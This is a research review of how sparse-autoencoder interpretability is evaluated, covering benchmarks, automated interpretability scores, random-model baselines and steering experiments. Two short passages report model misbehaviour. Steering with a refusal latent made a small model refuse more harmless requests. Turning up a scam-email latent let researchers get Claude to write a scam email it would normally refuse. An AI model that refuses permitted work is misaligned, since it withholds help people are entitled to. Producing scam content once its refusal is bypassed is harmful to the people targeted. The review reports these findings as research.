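Even an SAE with the correct L0 can fail to recover the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, counting cosine similarity above 0.8 as recovery. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%.

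When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This toy model leaves out correlations between features and is much more crowded than the one in *Sparse but Wrong*, but it shows that SAEs can explain the same share of the variance while recovering very different numbers of features.

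### SAEBench

*SAEBench*, a benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, was the main attempt to replace the single plot with several tests. It has eight measures.

| Measure | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions |
| Automated interpretability | whether a language model can predict when a latent fires from a description |
| Sparse probing | whether one or a few latents can identify a labelled concept, such as sentiment |
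| Absorption | whether a first-letter latent fails to fire where it should |
| RAVEL | whether swapping latents can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether zeroing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether zeroing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

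The team trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0s from 20 to 1,000.

Large gains on the sparsity-reconstruction curve partly carried over to other measures. ReLU SAEs were the worst at reconstruction, and every other design beat them on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Among the newer designs, the curve was a poor predictor of the other results. Matryoshka SAEs were behind TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on the curve but scored best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than SAEs trained with p-annealing, a modified sparsity penalty from Karvonen's board-game work, but the p-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption. ReLU SAEs did best on one test, identifying labelled concepts with a single latent, when they had 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200.

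Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but they made absorption and SCR worse for most designs other than Matryoshka. Someone choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would therefore have chosen a large dictionary with latents that isolate concepts less well.

The best L0 also depended on the test. TPP and RAVEL scores were best at L0s above 400, while readability was often better at low L0. The team suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is lower than the roughly 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* indicates.

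Chanin (2026), who helped create SAEBench, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that some of its measures were unreliable. He ran the tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The TPP score with 50 latents zeroed averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, so two SAEs would need to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to tell them apart. He then trained four SAEs and tested them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents zeroed, both TPP and SCR scores got worse as training went on, which would make an untrained SAE appear better than a trained one.

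Chanin concluded that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, whose advantage was clearest on tests of separating concepts. The evidence for their low absorption doesn't depend on these two measures.

The remaining tests were also noisier than people had assumed. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other tests used 113 labelled datasets, compared with 5 in SAEBench's original version. The metrics ranked very different SAEs in broadly similar orders (an average rank correlation of 0.44), but their rankings of the similar variants were almost unrelated (0.08).

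Relying on reconstruction was partly justified, because no other measure was as stable. But a stable measure can still be consistently wrong, as in the toy model where the perfect SAE scored worse than an imperfect one.

### Random and partly frozen dictionaries

Low noise also doesn't help if a meaningless dictionary can score well. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with some parts kept at or near random values. One version froze the decoder directions at random values, and another froze the encoder vectors. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. They had noticed that an SAE's error falls steeply early in training while its directions barely move.

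The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses one or five latents, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing column gives the RAVEL score.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
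| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say frozen SAEs match trained ones. Their headline figures of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing come from different frozen SAEs, and no single frozen SAE matched the trained one on both. Across the layers, models and designs they tested, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

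Soft-frozen latents can also learn a good deal about real features. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point, compared with about 0.02 for typical random directions. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the possible similarity to the feature to about 0.31, but it reduced the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

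The gaps are still small for tests meant to show whether an SAE has found real features. With one latent, the trained SAE beat the completely random decoder by 0.03. In Chanin's audit, two SAEs had to differ by about 0.035 on this test before single runs could separate them. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment of SAEs themselves, and suggest that new designs should clearly beat the frozen versions.

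Makelov and colleagues found that an SAE with a frozen random decoder was significantly worse than a trained one at editing on their sentence-completion task. Random directions may have done better on RAVEL because it learns which latents to swap and can swap many at once, whereas Makelov and colleagues allowed only two latents to change per edit.

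## Automated interpretability scores as evidence

Korznikov's partly frozen SAEs scored almost as well as trained ones on automated interpretability. This is a problem because the score is the main evidence that latents are readable. Automated interpretability dates from 2023, when OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to SAEs later that year.

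### From example texts to a score

An open-source version from October 2024, by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, shows the usual steps:

1. Run the language model and its SAE over a large body of text (here, 10 million tokens) and record where each latent fires.
2. Show another language model, the explainer, 40 short passages on which a latent fires, with the firing tokens marked. The explainer writes a short description.
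3. Give a scorer, which is also a language model, the description and some new passages. It predicts where the latent fires.
4. Compare the predictions with the latent's real activations.

Cunningham and colleagues scored descriptions by the correlation between predicted and actual activations, a method called simulation. Paulo and colleagues thought a description should mainly distinguish text that activates a latent from text that doesn't, so they replaced simulation with simpler tests. As a check on these tests, people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts.

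| Method | What the scorer does | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | predicts a strength for every token | 0.60 | at least $3,600 |
| Detection | says whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | says whether the marked tokens are the ones on which it fires | 0.69 | $676 |

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers, and the explainer describes it as "the word bank". The description will score well on fuzzing, because the marked token is always "bank", but it will fail on detection when a passage about finance contains the word.

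Anthropic researchers had tried a different approach in August 2024 that used no written descriptions of latents. They often found that a latent fired on one prompt but not on a similar one, although their interpretation of the latent fitted both. A "flower" latent, for instance, might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. In their contrastive test, Claude wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which involved a given concept, such as photosynthesis or a beached whale. When a latent fired on just one sentence of a pair, Claude read other texts on which the latent fired and guessed which sentence had made it fire. In their sort test, Claude read the texts on which each of two latents fired most strongly and decided which latent would fire on a new text.

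The team used these tests to compare six kinds of SAE with about 260,000 latents each. The newer designs beat the standard one, but the tests couldn't reliably separate the newer designs from each other. The team chose three metrics from many candidates because they tracked the training loss, and it already believed that a lower loss meant better latents. Those metrics are therefore weak evidence for that belief.

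### Weak activations

A description depends on which passages the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that showing it only the passages with the strongest activations gave concise, specific descriptions that were much less accurate for weaker activations. Sampling passages from the whole range of activations gave descriptions that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

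If the scoring also relies on the strongest activations, the score won't show the drop in accuracy on weaker ones. Suppose a description fits every passage in the top tenth of a latent's activations and 40% of the rest. It scores 100% on the top tenth but fits only 46% of all the passages on which the latent fires (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 40%).

Weak activations aren't necessarily mistakes. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggested that a model might use weak activations to represent related ideas or low confidence, but that interference or a poorly trained SAE could also be responsible. In any of these cases, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is misleading about the weak activations.

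### Failures to fire

Another latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was supposed to be about Rwanda, but a reader of the paper noticed that it didn't fire on the word "Rwanda". The standard scores mostly miss this kind of failure.

Suppose one text in 1,000 is about tax fraud, and a latent fires on 20% of those texts and no others. In a million texts, 1,000 are about tax fraud and the latent fires on 200 of them, so its precision is 100% (200/200) and its recall is 20% (200/1,000). The explainer receives only texts from those 200 and outputs "tax fraud".

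For detection, the scorer gets 100 texts on which the latent fires and 100 random texts on which it doesn't. It correctly labels all of the firing texts. Of the 999,800 texts on which the latent is silent, 800 (0.08%) are about tax fraud. A random sample of 100 has a 92% chance of containing none of these, in which case the latent scores 100%. If all the silent texts in the test were about tax fraud, it would score 50%, no better than guessing. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar proposal to test descriptions on silent texts that are close in meaning.

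Simulation usually has the same problem, because researchers save money by testing on only the strongest activations and a few random texts. In the tax fraud example, the correlation between prediction and firing is about 0.45 across all million texts, but usually close to 1 on such a sample. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ranked 17 metrics by how well they identified correct descriptions in GPT-2 small. Ordinary correlation came first, with 0.99 out of 1, and correlation on top-and-random samples came 15th, with 0.67.

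Before SAEs became popular, there was evidence that automated scores could overrate explanations of neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 of GPT-4's top-scoring neuron descriptions. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the texts that fitted its description, and the description covered half of the texts on which the neuron fired. A measure combining the two had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's original scores. The correlation is hard to interpret because all 300 original scores were high and varied little, but the low averages show that a high score did not guarantee an accurate description.

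Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the sensitivity of SAE latents without using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of those made the latent fire. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

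They also checked whether the new passages were similar to the texts that usually make a latent fire. People who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that failed to make the latent fire as "indistinguishable" from its usual texts, compared with 83% of the passages that succeeded.

Most readable latents did well on this test, and only a minority failed badly. However, Tian and colleagues had to leave out about 79% of the latents they sampled, mostly because these fired too rarely or didn't fire on shortened passages. The test can also miss labels that are far too broad. If a latent labeled "deception" fires only on faked test results, the new passages will be about faked test results too, so the latent will look sensitive.

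Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven SAE designs. Absorption probably explains part of this. Interpretability scores tend to rise with dictionary size, so someone relying on them would miss the drop in sensitivity.

Scoring latents individually also hides the relationships between them. *DECODE* (2026) describes pairs of latents that split a concept arbitrarily, such as two that fire on different mathematical terms. Each looks fine by itself, and the same description may fit both. Anthropic's sort test was meant to detect a similar problem. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce splitting and absorption, and reports that it made no significant difference to the interpretability score. If the method works as intended, the score doesn't detect reductions in splitting and absorption.

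### How often latents fire

Researchers usually report the plain average score over a sample of latents. This treats a latent that fires on one token in a million the same as one that fires on every second token. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommended also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

weighted score = Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of latent i and pᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. The denominator is L0, so the weighted score is the average score over all latent firings. It is a better guide to what a person will find when they look up the active latents on an ordinary piece of text.

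The team described an extreme case in which most latents each detect one specific pair of tokens, while a small group of other latents does all the real reconstruction. If 98,000 latents of the first kind each score 1 and 2,000 of the second kind each score 0, the plain average is 0.98. If each latent of the first kind fires on one token in 100,000 and each of the second kind fires on half of all tokens, the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.98/1,001, or about 0.001.

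Weighting changed the results for real SAEs too. Smith and colleagues trained several SAE designs with 131,000 latents on a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages mostly fell as L0 rose. At every sparsity level, latents that fired more often tended to be less interpretable.

They also tried a sparsity penalty that discourages latents from firing very often. This tended to raise the weighted score but made reconstruction modestly worse. They worried that the penalty might break up a frequent, unreadable latent into several rarer, equally unreadable ones. That wouldn't raise the weighted score, because the pieces would have the same combined frequency as the original. But they weren't sure that frequent latents should be removed at all, since some may have a meaning nobody has worked out yet.

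### SAEs trained on random transformers

A latent can also be readable because the text is, regardless of what the model has learned. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on transformers that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in these versions:

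| Version | What is random |
| --- | --- |
| Trained | nothing |
| Step 0 | everything, as it was before training began |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | every weight, at the same scale as in the trained model |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | every weight except those that convert tokens to vectors and back |
| Control | the vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token appears |

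The SAEs had 32 active latents per token. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For Pythia-6.9B, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between versions was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Reconstruction metrics were also often similar for trained and random versions.

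Heap and colleagues offered two possible explanations. One is that the input to the transformer is already a sparse combination of features, and that random weights preserve this. If the input is x = Dz + noise, where z holds the strengths of many features, mostly near zero, and D holds their directions, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

The multiplication leaves the strengths z unchanged and only gives each feature a new direction, so an SAE can look for the same features as before. The other possibility is that random networks make their inputs sparser. The researchers found some evidence for both explanations in toy experiments but couldn't say which matters more in transformers.

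The published examples help explain the result. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, some latents fired on "papers", "small" and "tasks". The same token can produce similar activations each time even in a model that has learned nothing, and a latent that fires on one token is easy to describe.

To measure this, they computed how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

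H = −Σₜ qₜ ln qₜ

where qₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers. In the random ones it stayed lower, and latents with high entropy tended to have poor interpretability scores. Only the trained model had latents with high entropy and good scores, as we'd expect of an abstract concept that many different words can express.

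In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of the work on hedging, replied that the result more likely shows that automated interpretability is still poor. He expected it to improve as language models get better at writing specific descriptions. Heap and colleagues mostly agree with him. They claim that the average scores can't establish that SAEs on trained models find learned features, and explicitly don't claim that the SAEs fail to find them.

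Better descriptions probably won't fix this. A perfect description of the "papers" latent would be "the word papers", and it would get a perfect score even in a random model. Researchers need to either use a score that measures something else or report a random model's score alongside the trained model's. Other measurements seem to distinguish trained models from random ones. Karvonen's SAEs recovered much more of the structure of chess from trained models than from random ones, and the latents that reappear across seeds mostly disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues used an untrained GPT-2.

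### Readability and steering

Even a latent with an accurate description may not affect the model as the description suggests. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts on which it fires have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. They proposed scoring such latents by how well a description predicts the effect of turning them up. This intervention score correlated slightly negatively with the fuzzing score.

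In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the average interpretability score of each of 90 SAEs with its average steering score. The SAEs covered three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. The steering score, from the benchmark AxBench, reflects whether the steered model includes the intended concept while still following instructions and writing fluently.

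The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores were weakly related, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.30 and a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. At L0s of about 520 and 820 it was slightly negative, but not significantly different from zero.

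Wang and colleagues suspected that latents that don't steer the model were obscuring a stronger relationship between interpretability and steering. They therefore selected latents by how much turning each one up changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores by about 53% on average compared with the best existing selection method, but the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero.

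These results compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a readable latent steers better than an unreadable one in the same SAE. They do mean that choosing an SAE for its interpretability score is a poor way to get one that steers well, especially if someone will select the latents anyway.

### What the scores are good for

Large score differences under the same procedure are still informative. Paulo and colleagues found that latents scored much higher than neurons, even after they made the neurons sparser by keeping only the most active ones on each token. This agrees with the blind human ratings in Bricken's paper. Small differences between SAEs are harder to trust, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a 2026 paper, attributes most of the variance in scores to choices made in the scoring pipeline.

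The language model judge is probably not the weakest part of automated interpretability scoring. In a check for *C²R*, GPT-5-mini's judgements matched people's 97.3% of the time, and its scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 with those of the larger GPT-5. But a judge can only assess the texts it is given, and it can agree perfectly with people on an unrepresentative sample.

A high score is evidence that when a latent fires strongly, the text probably fits the description. That is enough to search a large SAE for latents worth testing. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a latent is uninterpretable. Tian and colleagues inspected latents with low scores but high sensitivity and found that most seemed interpretable. They attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated evaluation.

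## Steering with latents and its side effects

Automated interpretability tests whether a description predicts when a latent fires. In steering, researchers change the latent's value while the model runs to see how the output changes. Steering was also the most obvious practical use for an SAE, since a developer might be able to reduce bias or increase honesty without retraining the model.

### How steering works

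Templeton and colleagues steered by clamping. For every token, they split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, set one latent j to a chosen value α, and added the error back. The result is

x′ = x + (α − fⱼ(x)) dⱼ

A simpler method skips the encoder and adds a fixed amount of the latent's decoder direction:

x′ = x + α dⱼ

Researchers usually express α as a multiple of the latent's highest activation on a large sample of text. If that maximum is 8 and they steer at 10 times that, α is 80. On a token where the latent is inactive, clamping and simple addition both add 80 units of its direction. On a token where its activation is already 6, clamping adds 74 units and simple addition adds 80, so the two methods are almost the same at high strengths. They differ at low strengths, because clamping a latent to zero switches it off, while adding zero does nothing.

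### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to 10 times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic put this version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Simon Willison (2024), in a blog post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The demonstration became the best-known evidence for SAEs, partly because people could see the effect without knowing what an SAE was.

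Researchers had labelled the latent in this demonstration by looking only at text on which it fires. When they turned it on in conversations that had nothing to do with bridges, the model's behaviour changed in the way the label suggested. The same paper has many other examples. With a scam-email latent turned up, Claude wrote a scam email, which its training would normally lead it to refuse. With a code-error latent set to a large negative value, Claude was given a program with a bug and predicted the output the program would have had without the bug.

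Anthropic described the intervention behind Golden Gate Claude as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That is a fair description of the edit, but the bridge then turned up in answers to most questions, so the demo didn't show that steering has precise effects. Templeton and colleagues also usually had to push latents beyond any value they had observed in ordinary text. They suspected that this was because they changed one latent at a time, when several related ones would normally fire together. When they set a latent to about 100 times its observed maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token forever.

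The researchers had also picked out successful examples, and they compared latents with a simpler method in only seven cases. For each case, they built a steering vector by subtracting the average activations on one or two examples without the concept from the average on one or two examples with it. This vector worked about as well as the latent in two cases, and only the latent worked in the other five. They tuned the strengths by hand, and noted that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

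Earlier that spring, Conmy and Nanda had measured the effect of steering and the damage it did in GPT-2 XL. They started from an existing steering vector for anger, the difference between the activations on "Anger" and "Calm". One anger latent made up 16% of the total latent strength on the last token of "Anger". For the same rise in next-token loss, steering with this latent alone produced more completions containing angry words than the original vector did. Counting angry words was a crude measure, though, and it missed a completion beginning "I think you're a fool".

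Their results for a vector about weddings were less clear. When they kept only the latents that looked relevant, the vector steered much worse than the original. Some of the latents that mattered were active on the prompt they had subtracted, "I do not talk about weddings constantly", and they couldn't explain why. In this small test, someone choosing latents by their labels would have missed some that made steering work. The original vector did improve when they removed two latents for blank spaces.

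### The studies of late 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* tested steering on Claude 3 Sonnet more systematically. The team chose 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology from the SAE with 34 million latents, and set each to nine strengths between −20 and 20. At each strength, the model answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU), medical research (PubMedQA), nine kinds of social bias (BBQ), abortion, and immigration.

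For all 29 latents, strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's accuracy on the knowledge tests, and accuracy fell sharply outside that range. If the units are the same as in the May paper, Golden Gate Claude's setting of 10 was well outside it. Within the usable range, the latents did change the model's answers, but often on the wrong topics too:

| Latent turned up | What the team measured | Change |
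| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender bias awareness | gender bias | up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | age bias | up 13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | anti-abortion answers | up 50% |
| Anti-abortion stance | anti-immigration answers | up 21.6% |
| Immigration latent | anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |

The anti-abortion latent doesn't seem to fire on text about immigration, but it affected immigration answers more than the latent specifically about immigration did.

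Turning up a latent for *awareness* of gender bias can increase measured gender bias. It seems to make the model focus on gender, and a bias benchmark can count that as bias. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) shows that without steering, Claude offers versions with both "she" and "he" when completing the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Templeton and colleagues found that with the latent turned up, Claude favoured female pronouns and discussed how most nurses have historically been women.

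Two latents, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives latent reduced the age bias score by 17% and the overall score by about 3%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. But in a preliminary comparison, prompts were about as sensitive and specific as latents at changing the model's answers on abortion and immigration. This was a warning that a method that requires much less work might do the same job. The team had tested only 29 latents out of millions, and its estimates were noisy because it sampled just ten answers per question.

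In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) turned up refusal latents in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model resisted harmful requests better, but it also refused more safe requests and got worse at factual recall and reasoning. We should expect some of this, because steering by a fixed amount raises the model's tendency to refuse a question about cooking as much as one about explosives. Anthropic suggested changing one latent only when another is active, but hadn't tried it.

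Sviatoslav Chalnev, Matthew Siu and Arthur Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used SAEs to measure side effects. They generated text with and without a steering vector, ran an SAE on both sets of text, and compared how strongly each latent fired on average. This works for any steering vector, including one that didn't come from an SAE. They then fitted a linear function that predicts the changes Δ from the vector s:

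Δ ≈ Ms + b

With this function, they could look for a vector that raises one chosen latent and disturbs the others as little as possible. Suppose steering with latent A's direction raises A by 1 and latent B by 0.8, while steering with B's direction raises only B, by 1. Subtracting 0.8 of B's direction from A's should then cancel the side effect. Chalnev and colleagues reported that their vectors balanced effect and coherence better than the latents' own directions or vectors made by contrasting examples. But an SAE can't detect side effects that none of its latents capture, so this method has the gaps described earlier too.

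### Why side effects arise

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that produces it. Suppose that a concept adds (1, 0) to an activation with two entries, and that formal writing adds varying amounts of (1, 1). The first entry alone is a poor detector, since formality changes it too. The direction (1, −1) is a perfect detector, because it gives 1 for the concept and 0 for any amount of formality. But

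(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1)

so anyone who steers with the detector adds the concept twice over and also makes the text less formal.

An SAE's encoder vectors are detectors of this kind, which is a good reason to steer with decoder directions. But decoder directions have problems too, because they are trained to reconstruct activations without measuring their effect on the output. After absorption, steering with the latent for "short" also pushes the model towards "starts with S". The anti-abortion latent may similarly carry part of a broader conservative outlook. Anthropic suggested that correlations between concepts could explain its immigration result, but didn't test this.

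A latent can also fire strongly and have little influence on the output. Templeton and colleagues compared how strongly latents fired with how much the answer changed when each one was switched off. Across two prompts, the correlation was only 0.12. One of the prompts asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers, his team, was among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but was only the 70th most active. Choosing latents by how strongly they fire will often turn up ones that barely affect the output.

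Steering at high strength increases the effect of any overlap between directions. Suppose the steered latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the direction of some other feature, and neither normally exceeds a strength of 1. At its normal maximum, the latent adds 0.1 of the other feature, which later layers may treat as noise. At 10 times the maximum, it adds 1, as if the other feature were fully present. In a model with many overlapping features, strong steering would disturb many of them at once, which would explain why steering does little harm up to a point and then quickly ruins the model's answers.

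### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAE latents with other methods on a much larger scale. Earlier benchmarks had used a small set of tasks or, like Chalnev's, started every text with a fixed opening. AxBench used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and two in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The concepts were the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. For the methods that need training, GPT-4o-mini and the Gemma models generated 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

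In the detection task, each method had to recognise text containing the concept. Some test texts were deliberately difficult, using a related word in a different sense. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

In the steering task, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while working in the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

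score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero, as when a model talks about the bridge and ignores the question. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions, chose the best strength and scored it on five other instructions.

| Method | What it does | Detection | Steering | Wins against SAE latents |
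| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | asks for the concept in words | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | trains an edit to the activations | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | retrains all the weights (2B only) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | trains a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
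| SAE latent | uses the latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| Linear probe | trains a classifier and steers with its direction | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The scores are averages over the four layers. SAE latents scored far below prompting and fine-tuning. They also scored below difference of means, but by a smaller margin, and the two were nearly tied in the later layers of both models. Still, difference of means takes a few lines of code and a small set of examples, while training an SAE takes billions of activations.

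The linear probe detected concepts as well as difference of means did but steered less than half as well. Wu and colleagues also found a gap between detection and steering with SAEs. When they used the labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

The benchmark may have been hard on SAEs. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels came from automated interpretability, which tends to describe particular tokens and miss abstract concepts, so some latents were tested on concepts they don't represent. The SAEs for the 2B model were trained on its base version instead of the instruction-tuned version. SAEs also don't need anyone to name the concepts in advance. Prompting had an advantage because the models had been trained to follow prompts. AxBench also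 didn't test whether steering holds up better than prompting when users try to get around it, which was O'Brien and colleagues' reason for wanting to steer. But including a named concept in an answer is close to what Golden Gate Claude did, and a sentence of instructions worked much better than a latent at that task.

### Choosing latents by what they do

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied later in 2025, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They argued that people had been choosing latents by the text that makes them fire, and should choose them by their effect on the output. Their output score starts by finding the tokens that a latent's decoder direction should make more likely. It then measures how much the rank and probability of those tokens go up when the latent is turned up:

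output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered), where P = (1 − best rank / vocabulary size) × highest probability

Suppose the best of these tokens ranks 5,000th out of 256,000 without steering, with a probability of 0.0001. When the latent is turned up, the token ranks first, with a probability of 0.3. The output score is then about 0.3. A latent that activates on a concept but doesn't promote any related words scores near zero. Arad and colleagues reported that dropping latents with low output scores made steering two to three times better.

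Wang and colleagues found a smaller gain when they tested the output score on their own SAEs, alongside their selection by change in confidence. These are the average AxBench steering scores:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting latents clearly helps, and it seems to bring them close to difference of means but leave them far behind prompting. At the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, AxBench reported scores of 0.322 for difference of means, 0.602 for LoRA and 1.075 for prompting. The comparison is rough because the SAEs and concepts were different.

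Part of the gain also comes from averaging over easier concepts, since selection removes latents that steer badly along with their concepts. This suits a researcher who wants some latents that work, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to control a particular behaviour whose latent has been dropped. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably makes their figures somewhat optimistic.

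*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports the most favourable result for SAEs so far. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the labels were the problem, so they relabelled Gemma Scope latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A latent matched a tag if it fired on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and seldom did so in other posts. They left out tags with too few posts and latents with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B at two layers.

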